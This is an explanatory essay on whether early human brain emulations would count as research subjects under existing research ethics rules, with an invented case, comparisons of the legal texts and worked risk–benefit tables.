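# The first human brain emulations as subjects of human research ethics

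## What a first human emulation would involve and what research ethics requires

A human brain emulation is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a scan and meant to reproduce that person's mind. Nobody has made one, and some researchers deny that anyone could. The modern technical discussion goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

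An early attempt to emulate a human brain would be an experiment. If the emulation can think and feel, it would be an experiment on someone who might start out with damaged memory or speech and would never have signed a consent form. Human research ethics consists of the codes, laws and committees that govern which experiments on people may go ahead. It took its present shape after the Second World War, in response to experiments that doctors had forced on prisoners.

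Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as something that matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation as something that matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the diarist would either have the memory trace or report that it has none.

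### From a brain to a running model

The first step is to preserve the brain, which can begin only after the volunteer (the biological person who agrees to have their brain preserved and scanned) is legally dead. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, know of no jurisdiction that lets a preservation team begin earlier. The team can then pump in chemical fixatives such as formaldehyde, which hold the brain's structure in place by linking proteins together but alter its molecules. Alternatively, it can load the tissue with antifreeze compounds and cool it to a glassy state, which risks damage from ice and poisoning by the compounds. Some protocols do both. The team needs to start quickly because a brain without blood flow deteriorates and clots can keep the preserving fluid out. A team waiting at the bedside can keep the delay to a few minutes.

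Scanning comes next, and it destroys the brain. The best current example is the map of a male fruit fly's nervous system, published in September 2026. The nervous system is about the size of a poppy seed. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut it into 66 pieces, imaged the surface of each piece, shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth as thick as a human hair, and imaged again. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year. A team that scanned a human volunteer this way could analyse the images again but could never repeat the scan.

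Software then reconstructs the wiring diagram, or connectome, by tracing each neuron from image to image. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several or fuses several into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes by hand. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour for the fly connectome at the equivalent of 44 years.

To turn a wiring diagram, or connectome, into a running model, the team would also need to specify the properties of each cell and each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another). The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a connectome gives the number of synapses between any two neurons, but not how strong they are, how long a signal takes to cross, or how readily the receiving cell fires. In small animals, researchers can record living neurons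 and adjust the model until it matches the recordings. They mostly can't do this in a human volunteer, because recordings of single human neurons come only from patients in clinical settings and cover minute volumes. The team would have to infer function from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Finally, the model has to run, and because a brain needs something to sense and move, engineers connect it in a loop to a simulated body. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the model updates, selected output neurons drive the body, and the movement changes the sensory input. The company Eon Systems built such a loop for a fly, with brain and body exchanging signals every 15 milliseconds.

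### Where the science stood in 2025 and 2026

The table follows the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, with the fly brought up to September 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once in a living animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half |
| Larval zebrafish | under a million | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | about 80% of the brain, slowly sampled |
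| Fruit fly | about 166,700 with nerve cord | complete maps, male and female | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex | up to about a million |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | tiny clinical samples |

People had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes the male fly brain map as the largest to date by number of neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly's.

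Computing power is not the main obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. Max Schons, the physician who led the 2025 survey, describes the run in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, so it took roughly ten hours. But the team had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of an author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, let alone how that person's cells were connected. The team had also cut the number of synapses per neuron to between a fifth and a tenth of the real figure.

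The estimated cost of wiring maps has fallen fastest. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a whole mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now thinks it could take five years and about $100 million (or the low hundreds of millions, as he says elsewhere in the same essay), largely because a neuron-tracing program from Google cuts the proofreading by a factor of about 80. For a first human emulation he suggests tens of billions of dollars and a date in the late 2040s, though he says he could be off by 20 to 50 years. Even the budget looks optimistic, since his own extrapolation from the mouse puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

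He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from many people's data. He sees transferring one person's memories and character as a further, more speculative step. A generic emulation would not be based on any single volunteer, but whether it could suffer would still be an open question.

Current work is a long way from either. In March 2026 Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and produces a handful of behaviours. Its builders set the links between brain and body by hand,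 trained separate controllers to do the walking, and largely left out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" six months later, after hobbyists had used the newer fly map to play video games.

### Why early attempts would probably go wrong

Every step can introduce a fault that later impairs the emulation's memory, speech, mood or reasoning. On present evidence, a first attempt would very likely produce an impaired emulation, if it produced a mind at all.

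Memory is the clearest case, because neuroscientists think the brain stores memories largely in its pattern of synapses, and reconstructions miss some synapses. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that omissions could erase or distort what the person remembered, much as retrograde amnesia does after a head injury. Even errors that are rare as a share of the volume scanned may add up. An emulation with accurate wiring but inaccurate rules for changing its synapses might remember the volunteer's wedding but forget what happened ten minutes ago. This is an inference from what synapses seem to do, and nobody has tested it in a human-scale model.

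The brain can also be damaged before the scan. McKenzie and colleagues list stroke, dementia and a prolonged dying process among the conditions that may destroy the structures that hold memory and personality before preservation. Other faults remain because the budget is limited. More computing time improves the reconstruction, but with diminishing returns, so the sponsor (the organisation that starts, funds and is responsible for the study) has to decide how many errors to leave in.

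Animal studies would detect only some of this. Researchers could test whether a mouse emulation remembers a route the mouse had learned through a maze, but the emulation couldn't tell them whether it felt confused.

### Pausing, saving and copying

At any instant, a running emulation is a very long list of numbers in a computer's memory. The team can store that list as a saved state, from which the emulation can restart. The team pauses the emulation if it halts it and keeps a saved state, and deletes it if it halts it and destroys every saved state, after which it cannot resume. The team can also make a copy by starting a second emulation from the same scan or saved state, or return the emulation to an earlier saved state and discard everything that happened since.

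An emulation could be paused without ageing and restored from a saved copy. A patient under general anaesthetic continues to age and may die, and no hospital has an earlier version of them to restore. An emulation's running speed could also be changed. Subjective time, the time an emulation would experience, is clock time multiplied by running speed. One hour of clock time would contain ten hours of distress at ten times normal speed, but only thirty seconds at the Fudan rate, which is 1/120 of normal speed.

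### Whether an emulation would be conscious

People who expect an emulation to be conscious mostly reason from function. If a mind depends on what neurons do to one another, and a computer reproduces all of that, it should reproduce the mind too. In the best-known argument, from the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the philosopher David Chalmers in 1995, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience disappeared, then either it vanished when a single neuron was replaced or it faded while the person sincerely reported that nothing was wrong, and Chalmers finds both hard to believe. Linssen and Koene assume the conclusion and write that a running emulation would have sensations and a sense of identity.

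Opponents deny that a mind can be separated from its biological material in this way. The biologist Johannes Jaeger, in *The myth of mind uploading*, an essay published by Flux in 2026, argues that the other side confuses a computation, which is an abstraction people draw from continuous chemical, electrical and mechanical processes in living tissue, with the processes themselves. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), holds that optimism about emulation is misplaced and offers considerations in favour of a biological theory, on which consciousness depends on the living material of brains. If they are right, an emulation could plead without being conscious. Jaeger adds that experiments cannot test the functional view even in principle. That seems fair, but it applies equally to his own denial, so a committee cannot wait for an experiment to settle the question.

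### The founding texts of research ethics

The Nuremberg Code of 1947 is the oldest of the modern texts. American judges set out its ten points in their verdict on German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Under the first point, the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Others require earlier animal experiments, allow the subject to end the experiment, and require the scientist in charge to stop it if injury, disability or death seems likely.

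The World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' organisations, followed in 1964 with the Declaration of Helsinki, which its *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* describes as a high-level statement of principles. The Declaration calls for a written protocol, approval by an independent committee before work begins, and continuing attention to risk. The Association adopted the latest revision in October 2024. This version uses "participants" where earlier ones used "subjects", and Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024) highlights its treatment of consent as an ongoing process rather than a single signature. The opening paragraph of the *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) also applies the principles to research on identifiable human material or data.

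In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. After the study was exposed, a national commission wrote the Belmont Report, published in 1979, which rests on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible and weighing any remaining harm against the expected benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it.

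American regulators turned these ideas into the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal departments adopted in 1991 and revised in 2017. Unlike the other three texts, it has direct legal force, but mainly over research that those departments conduct or fund. Whether any of the four texts covers emulations is a separate legal question.

A review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee elsewhere, oversees each study. Under the Common Rule it has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Before a study starts, the board reviews the plan to check that the researchers have kept risks as low as they can, that the likely benefits and knowledge justify the remaining risks, that subjects are chosen fairly, and that each subject, or someone legally entitled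 to decide for them, will give informed consent. The board can require changes to the plan or reject it, and it can suspend a study already running if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

### An invented case: Ms A

In this invented case, Ms A is 61 and has a fatal motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. She has full decisional capacity, meaning she can understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate her decisions. She volunteers for a first human emulation. After her lawful assisted death, a team immediately preserves her brain and then scans it.

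The team runs the emulation in short sessions and saves its state every hour. On day 3 it speaks with difficulty and forgets within minutes what people have told it, and then it says "stop this".

The team cannot immediately tell what has gone wrong. Motor neurone disease kills cells in the brain as well as the spinal cord and often damages speech, so the slurring may be an accurate reproduction of Ms A's illness. It may equally come from missed synapses or a poor link to the simulated voice. The forgetting looks more like a fault in the model. The team can pause the emulation within seconds and still has the saved states from days 1 and 2.

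## Whether an emulation counts as a human subject

A review board first has to decide whether a proposal involves human subjects. If it doesn't, the board has no authority over the study, and the team could lawfully treat a request to stop from Ms A's emulation as ordinary program output. The answer differs for the volunteer before death, the preserved brain and its scan data, and the running emulation. Existing rules cover the volunteer fairly well and the running emulation hardly at all.

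### The Common Rule's definition

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom" an investigator does either of two things. The first is to obtain information or biospecimens (samples of tissue or fluid) by intervening or interacting with the individual, and then study them. The second is to obtain, use or generate private information or biospecimens that readily reveal who the individual is.

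The definition doesn't explain "living". On a biological reading, an emulation doesn't qualify because it has no cells or metabolism. A lawyer for the emulation could argue that it is living because it does the brain's work, and US states accept the irreversible loss of all brain function as death, even while a ventilator keeps the heart beating. This conclusion doesn't follow, because brain function may be necessary for life without being sufficient, just as a car needs an engine to run but an engine alone isn't a car.

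The lawyer's reading also makes it possible to question whether Ms A was dead when the team began slicing her brain. Legal death requires an irreversible loss of function, and if the emulation is Ms A, living again, her loss may have been reversed. In a 2018 paper on laboratory models of the human brain, the law professors Farahany and Greely and 15 colleagues noted that technology able to restore a person's lost brain function could undermine a diagnosis of brain death, though reviving a few neurons would not. A board that wanted to call the emulation living would therefore do better to call it a new individual than Ms A revived.

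It is also unclear whether an emulation is an "individual". In 2022 a US federal appeals court ruled that an AI system could not be the inventor on a patent, because "individual" in patent law means a human being. A sponsor's lawyers would probably cite that case first. But it doesn't settle the question, because nobody claimed that the AI system was human, and an emulation of Ms A might well claim to be. A 2002 federal statute defines "individual" in federal regulations to include every human infant born alive, but does not explicitly exclude anyone else.

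Legal scholars have considered a similar question about brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, report that an organoid is legally property and cannot at present be a natural person, because no mother has given birth to it. They suspect that this birth requirement is a shortcoming of the law. They reason that if a human individual dies when the brain loses its capacity to integrate the body, an organoid mature enough to integrate a body might be a human individual. They say the same of an organoid with the most primitive consciousness, since bioethicists often count a human body with minimal signs of consciousness as a human individual. An emulation could meet either test in function, but the case for an emulation is weaker because, unlike an organoid, it is not made of living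 human cells.

The phrase "about whom" is easy to apply if the emulation is a living individual. The regulation defines interaction as communication or interpersonal contact, and intervention as including manipulation of a subject's environment for research purposes. The team talks to the emulation and controls everything it senses, so all of days 1 to 3 would qualify. If the emulation is not a living individual, the information is about Ms A, who is dead, or about other people. Her husband is alive, and an emulation that remembers their marriage could tell the team private things about him. On a literal reading, he could be a human subject of the study even though the emulation is not.

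### Why research on the dead mostly falls outside the rules

The Common Rule covers only living individuals, so it didn't apply when surgeons tested pig kidneys in people who were legally dead but whose hearts were still beating. In September 2021 surgeons at NYU Langone Health in New York connected a gene-edited pig kidney to blood vessels in the leg of a woman declared brain-dead. A ventilator kept her body going for 54 hours while the kidney made urine. In 2023 the same hospital kept a pig kidney working in a dead man's body for 61 days. Either operation on a living patient would have needed full review as a trial on a human subject. For these experiments, the families gave permission and the hospital used its own special ethics committee.

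Other American laws do apply to the dead, but for narrower purposes. State laws on anatomical gifts determine who may donate a body, and federal privacy rules protect a dead person's medical records for 50 years. Farahany and Greely found that, for tissue studied outside a living person, the rules protecting research subjects cover only how researchers obtain, store, share and identify it. Researchers are largely free to decide what they then do with the tissue.

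When regulators revised the Common Rule, they proposed covering research on biospecimens even after the donor's identity was removed. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), dropped this proposal. It would have done little for a preserved brain, because the definition of a human subject would still have required a living donor.

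So an American board has its clearest authority over the project at the volunteer stage. Ms A is plainly a living individual while the team interviews her, tests her memory and records her brain activity for later comparison. If the study has federal support, the board has to approve that work, and it would be odd to do so without asking what the recordings are for. But the board must weigh risks to subjects, and if the emulation isn't a subject, its distress on day 3 doesn't obviously count.

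### The FDA, European and Helsinki definitions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American drugs and medical devices, has its own definition of a human subject. In its *Protection of Human Subjects* (1980), as in force in June 2026, a human subject is an individual who takes part in research, whether by receiving the test article or by serving as a control. The definition omits the word "living", which might help an emulation qualify, but under the next sentence a subject may be "either a healthy human or a patient", and the consent requirement applies to involving "a human being".

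The test article is a further obstacle, because it has to be a drug, a device or another product that the FDA regulates. The definition assumes that the person and the product are separate, but here the software is the only candidate for both. A sponsor that advertised emulation as a treatment for fatal illness might bring its software under FDA regulation as a device. Even then, the natural recipient of the treatment would be Ms A.

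The FDA's separate rules for device studies extend a little further into the second stage. The text on the legal website LegalFix defines a subject as a human who takes part as someone "on whom or on whose specimen an investigational device is used". A preserved brain is a specimen, but the clause applies only if the scanner is itself a medical device under investigation, and an electron microscope that maps a dead person's neurons probably isn't one.

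The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), is the easiest to rule out. It defines a clinical study as an investigation "in relation to humans" into the effects or safety of medicinal products, and a subject as an individual who receives the product under test or serves as a control. Preserving, scanning and running a brain does not test a medicine. If the team later tried a simulated antidepressant on the emulation, they would be changing numbers in a model, and nobody would receive a medicine.

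The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki has the widest scope, because it extends to identifiable human material and data and does not require the person to be alive. It therefore covers the preserved brain and the scan. Researchers need consent to collect, store and reuse such material and data, and an ethics committee must approve and monitor any bank that holds them for indefinite use. However, the Declaration is legally binding only where national rules have adopted its terms. It is also limited to medical research, so the sponsor of a project meant to show that emulation is possible, rather than to study a disease, could claim that the Declaration does not apply.

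| Rule | Volunteer before death | Preserved brain and scan data | Running emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Yes, if a federal department funds, conducts or regulates the study | No, apart from private data about living relatives | Only if "living individual" includes it |
| FDA rules | Only if the team tests a regulated product on the volunteer | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | Only if the team tests a medicine | No | No |
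| Declaration of Helsinki | Yes, for medical research | Yes, as identifiable material and data | Arguably, as identifiable data |

### The argument that an emulation is identifiable data

The last cell of the table comes from *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018), a paper about choosing the first person to upload. It starts from the Declaration of Helsinki's clause on identifiable human material and data. An emulation consists of data, and nothing could identify a person more thoroughly than a working copy of their mind. Research on the emulation is therefore arguably research on identifiable human data, to which the Declaration applies. The paper quotes an older version of the Declaration, but *DoH2013 vs DoH2024* (Reiter, 2024) confirms that the current version keeps the clause.

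The argument works for getting the project in front of an ethics committee. It avoids any dispute over whether software can be alive or conscious, and a committee could accept it immediately.

The weakness of treating an emulation as data is that rules about data protect the person whom the data describe. A hospital keeps Ms A's file confidential for her sake, and the file has no interests of its own. If the emulation is only data about Ms A, the committee would ask whether she agreed to its creation and whether outsiders could read it. Her signed consent and a well-encrypted server would satisfy both points. If the emulation asked to stop, that wouldn't count as withdrawing consent, because the data subject is Ms A and she didn't make the request.

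Privacy rules can work against the emulation. Deleting personal data when a study no longer needs them is normally good practice, but here it would destroy the emulation. Data also normally lose protection once they can no longer be linked to an identifiable person. A generic emulation, built from many people's brains, would never have had that link and so would get no protection under this argument, although it might be just as able to suffer as Ms A's.

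Feygin and colleagues soon stop treating the emulation as a file and expect it to function as a separate individual. They ask whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that refused to work, and whether a contract it "had no part in signing" could bind it. These questions concern what researchers owe to the emulation, and the data clause can't resolve them.

### Four ways to close the gap

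A board could define "living" by function, so that anything that does what a living human brain does would count. This would protect emulations from the first one onward, without new legislation. But any sponsor could challenge the interpretation, and another board could reject it. The board would also have to decide how much function is enough, which is hardest to judge in an impaired emulation.

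Extending protection by policy is less dramatic and more secure. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lets the head of a federal department require research that the Common Rule does not otherwise cover to comply with some or all of its requirements. Department heads also have the final say on whether the rule covers a particular activity, provided that they follow the principles of the Belmont Report. So the head of a department that funded emulation research could require board review, monitoring and limits on risk without declaring that software is alive.

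The power is limited to research that the department conducts, supports or regulates, so it might not cover research that a company funds itself. Some of the requirements would also need rewriting. The consent rules, for instance, are written for subjects whom researchers can ask before the study begins, but the emulation doesn't exist until the study is under way.

Animal-research law offers a third model. It protects subjects who can suffer but can't consent, without making them legal persons. Kataoka and colleagues note that the two usual reasons for such laws, the welfare of the animals and the feelings of the public, could apply to brain organoids. They could also apply to emulations. Existing statutes don't cover emulations, however. The British one, for example, protects living vertebrates "other than man" and living cephalopods such as octopuses, so it would exclude a human emulation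 both for being human and for not being a living animal.

New wording could fix that, but the standard of care would still be wrong. Researchers may cause an animal pain if the expected knowledge justifies it, and they routinely kill it when the study ends. They treat an animal's struggling as evidence of distress, not as a refusal. Animal rules are at best a minimum for an emulation that can say "stop this".

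Lawmakers could instead write a new category, with duties that begin when anyone runs a human brain model above a stated level of detail. This would cover private companies and generic emulations, and it wouldn't require a finding that the emulation is conscious. American regulations already set special conditions for research involving fetuses, and British law has long limited how many days researchers may keep a human embryo in the laboratory. Lawmakers adopted these rules without first settling whether the fetus or embryo is a person. The drawback is that a new category could take a long time to become law, since legislatures seldom act on a technology that doesn't exist.

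Of the four options, extending the rules by policy looks like the best first step for publicly funded research, but only a new statute would cover research without public funding.

### Protecting the emulation under doubt

All four options need a reason to protect something that may feel nothing. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposed a rule for such cases, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*. He said researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original system, and treat it accordingly. They would treat an emulated mouse like a laboratory mouse and an emulated human like a human.

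The rule's main attraction is that a board can apply it without a theory of consciousness, because the board only needs to know whose brain the team scanned. The rule needs care when the emulation is impaired. Ms A had full decisional capacity, but her emulation forgets within minutes what people tell it and may lack that capacity. The rule makes sense as an assumption about what the emulation might feel, but it could do harm if the board also used it to assume what the emulation can understand or decide.

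Farahany and Greely were more tentative about brain tissue. They thought consciousness in the organoids of 2018 was a remote possibility, since the largest were about 4 millimetres across and held two or three million cells. But they suggested that a more advanced model might need someone like a guardian, independent of the researchers, to represent its welfare. The case for a guardian is stronger for a human emulation, because it would have the organisation of a complete adult brain, with the simulated senses and body that organoids lack, and might be able to report its own distress.

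They also insisted that the research should continue. Most treatments for brain disorders that work in animals fail in people, and they argued that giving up better models would itself seem unethical when so many patients are suffering.

Sandberg saw another drawback to his rule. It forbids switching off an emulation in any condition in which doctors may not switch off a biological patient. A research programme could therefore end up with many damaged emulations that run on expensive computers, contribute nothing further to the science and have no realistic hope of a cure. Pausing them would remove most of the computing cost, because a saved state needs only storage, but someone would then have to decide whether pausing an emulation indefinitely counts as caring for it or abandoning it.

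A further objection is that false positives can also do serious harm. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, imagine rescuers who let five people die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to feel nothing. Denying moral consideration to systems that deserve it, however, could amount to slavery or murder. Because either error is so serious, they recommend not creating AI systems when it is unclear whether those systems would deserve human-level moral consideration. They call this the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle and offer it as a guideline that allows exceptions. They think it reasonable partly because creating such systems is optional and holding back is unlikely to do great harm.

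The policy would rule out the first human emulation if applied strictly, because nobody can say in advance whether the emulation would be conscious. A sponsor could answer that the attempt is hardly optional for a dying volunteer. That answer holds only if the emulation would preserve something the volunteer has reason to want, and the sponsor can't promise that it would.

The fire example is a much weaker objection to research protections than to full legal equality. If a board treats Ms A's emulation as a subject and the emulation feels nothing, the team loses time, pays for some monitoring and perhaps halts a useful experiment, but nobody dies. If the board wrongly denies the emulation protection, the team may ignore the pleas of someone in pain. With one emulation or a handful, that seems a good reason to protect them before the question of consciousness is settled. The balance could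 shift if thousands of copies competed with human patients for money.

### State laws that deny personhood to AI

The American states of Idaho and Utah have legislated in the other direction, though neither legislature was writing about emulations. In 2022 Idaho barred AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment from being granted personhood. In 2024 Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in a longer list of things that also includes AI.

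Idaho's law might still cover emulations. It doesn't define artificial intelligence, and a court could find that an emulation fits the ordinary meaning of the words because it is a manufactured program that thinks, if it thinks at all. The emulation's lawyer would answer that nobody designed this intelligence, since the team copied it from a human being, and only the hardware is artificial. If the court accepted that, the state could still argue that a computer is an inanimate object.

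Later bills are more restrictive. One introduced in Ohio in 2025 defines AI to include any software capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions, which would cover an emulation. It would also declare AI systems non-sentient under state law, regardless of the evidence in a particular case.

A state law denying emulations legal personhood would not settle whether an emulation is a human subject. The Common Rule's test is "living individual", and a state legislature can't change the meaning of that federal term. HHS allows state laws to give subjects additional protection, but nothing in that provision lets a state take federal protection away. Protection in research also doesn't depend on personhood, as the laws on laboratory animals show. A ban would matter more after something went wrong, because an emulation that is not a legal person would struggle to bring a claim in its own name.

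## Weighing the risks and benefits of a first attempt

If a board treats the emulation as a subject, either because it reads the rules that way or because the funding department has told it to, it has to judge whether a first attempt is worth the risk. This is harder than usual because the subject most likely to suffer doesn't exist when the board meets.

### What a board has to find

The Common Rule's approval criteria (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) require researchers to minimise risks by using procedures that fit a sound research design and don't expose subjects to unnecessary danger. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects, "if any", and to the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. A study with no benefit to its subjects can therefore pass if that knowledge is important enough. But researchers must still remove avoidable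 risks, however important the knowledge. For example, they must keep sessions short if short sessions would answer the question as well as long ones.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki is stricter. It requires researchers to be confident that they have assessed the risks adequately and can manage them, and it never allows the pursuit of knowledge to take precedence over a participant's interests. People who can't consent may take part only if the research is likely to benefit them personally, or if both risk and burden are minimal. An emulation can't consent before it exists, and an impaired one may be unable to consent afterwards. On a plain reading, a first attempt that will probably produce an impaired emulation or nothing at all fails this test, however much researchers would learn from it. The sponsor could reply that the volunteer has already consented, but that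 consent covers the emulation only if the volunteer and the emulation are the same person.

The research question also has to matter. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg said that reasoning alone won't settle whether software can suffer, and that researchers will start to get relevant information once they can ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. This justifies a first attempt less than it seems to, because an accurate model of the brain processes behind Ms A's speech would produce the answer "yes, I'm conscious" whether or not it felt anything. A first attempt could show more clearly whether preservation and scanning keep a person's memories intact, though researchers could answer part of that question more safely with animals.

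### Three parties with different stakes

In most trials of a new treatment, the patient who risks harm is also the one who may be cured. A first emulation could divide the risks and benefits among different parties. The volunteer hopes to survive as the emulation but risks whatever life she has left. The emulation risks pain, confusion and isolation, while society gains knowledge without experiencing any of that distress.

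The volunteer's risk depends on what would have happened without the study. American boards count only the risks that result from the research itself. If Ms A would have had an assisted death on the same day anyway, she loses little by taking part. If she dies six months early so that the team can preserve her brain before the disease damages it further, she loses those months. Sandberg compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of "success".

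IVF is a partial precedent, since the doctors who developed it took risks on behalf of children who didn't yet exist. But they were trying to produce healthy children for parents who would love them. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a hypothetical emulation called Emma. A company creates her for its own purposes, knowing that it will harm her and that the harm won't be mainly for her benefit. Bradley and Saad think it plausible that the company wrongs Emma by creating her, and their reasons don't depend on any objection to ordinary parenthood. Ms A's team could have better motives than Emma's company, but if it wants the emulation mainly as proof that the method works, much of the case against the company still applies to the team.

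A successful first emulation could also harm society. Bradley and Saad point out that emulations would cost far more to develop than to run, so companies could mass-produce them soon after the first success. An American review board should not count that among the risks of the study, because the Common Rule excludes the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. The fear that many copies would be exploited is therefore a matter for legislatures.

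### Compared with death, or with never existing

A board can judge an outcome a benefit or a harm only by comparing it with an alternative. If the emulation is a continuation of the volunteer, the alternative is death. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) takes this view and likens emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma. Even an impaired life might then be a gain, because many people with severe amnesia or speech loss want to go on living. An impaired life could also be worse than death, and the volunteer's own opinion about which impairments would make it so would be good evidence.

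If the emulation is a new being, the alternative is that it never exists, and the board runs into the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. The argument goes as follows:

1. An act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for someone who exists or will exist.
2. Without the study, this emulation would never have existed.
3. If its life is flawed but worth having, existing is not worse for it than never existing.
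4. So the team has not made things worse for the emulation, and if nobody else is worse off, creating it was not wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents steps 1 and 3 as intuitions that conflict with another intuition, that deliberately creating someone with a badly flawed life can still be wrong. Parfit kept that last intuition. According to Häyry's *The Unthinkable Conclusion*, he thought it could be wrong to create someone whose life is only just worth living, even though doing so doesn't wrong that person. A board that agreed with Parfit could refuse the study, but it couldn't say that it was protecting the emulation, which is awkward because the review system is designed to protect individual subjects.

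The problem may be less severe for emulations than for children. A couple who wait a year will conceive a different child, whereas a team that stores Ms A's preserved brain until scanners improve will build its emulation from the same brain, with the same memories. An impaired emulation could therefore complain, with more reason than a child could, that the team should have waited and made *it* properly. Philosophers could still dispute whether the later emulation would have been the same individual.

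One reply to the argument is that step 3 covers only lives worth having. If an emulation spends its whole existence in panic, its life is bad for it, and that seems enough for it to have been wronged, whether or not it would have been better off in some other condition. This reply deals with the worst outcomes, but not with an emulation that is confused and often frightened yet would still, on balance, rather exist.

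A more useful reply in that case is that creators owe whatever they create a minimum standard of life. Bostrom and Shulman want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough. They also advise against creating a mind that will probably be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist, since its creators might have engineered that attitude. Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the idea that a created mind has weaker claims on its creators because it owes them its existence. Their earlier paper, *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, opens with Frankenstein's creature claiming to be owed his maker's justice more than anyone else.

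A minimum standard suits a review board because the board doesn't have to compare a life with non-existence, which nobody knows how to do. It can ask whether the emulation would be free from severe pain and have some company, some control over its surroundings and a way to make the team stop. Deciding where to set the minimum is difficult, because one set too high would imply that many disabled people's lives are not good enough, which is false and insulting. The standard is easier to defend as a list of what the team must provide than as a judgment about which lives are worth living.

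### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A good life scores +100, no result scores 0, and the scores reflect only the emulation's welfare.

| Outcome | Chance | Value if the team can end an impaired run within hours | Value if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good life | 10% | +100 | +100 |
| Impaired emulation | 40% | −20 | −400 |
| No result | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | | **+2** | **−150** |

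The expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its chance. This is 10 − 8 + 0 = +2 with a reliable way to stop, and 10 − 160 + 0 = −150 without one. The chance of success and the quality of the good life are the same in both columns, so the whole difference comes from being able to stop.

On these numbers, the stop also has to be very reliable. If it failed in one impaired run out of 76, the expected value would fall to zero. It must be quick in subjective time too. If the team ran the emulation at ten times normal speed and the harm grew in proportion, −20 would become −200 and the total would be −70. The team would need permission to use the stop, which it might not have under Sandberg's rule of treating a human emulation like a human patient. If a sponsor is bound by that rule and has no acceptable alternative, such as pausing, the right-hand column applies however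 good its off switch is.

A plan expected to do more harm than good remains so even if the emulation might not be conscious. If there is only a 50% chance that the emulation feels anything, and an unfeeling emulation counts as 0, the two totals halve to +1 and −75. Their signs stay the same because the doubt reduces the expected benefits and harms by the same proportion. A sponsor can't consistently promise the volunteer survival while telling the board that the emulation's distress probably isn't real.

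The volunteer's losses do change the result. If the emulation is a continuation of Ms A, and she loses 5 by dying early whatever happens next, the result falls from +2 to −3.

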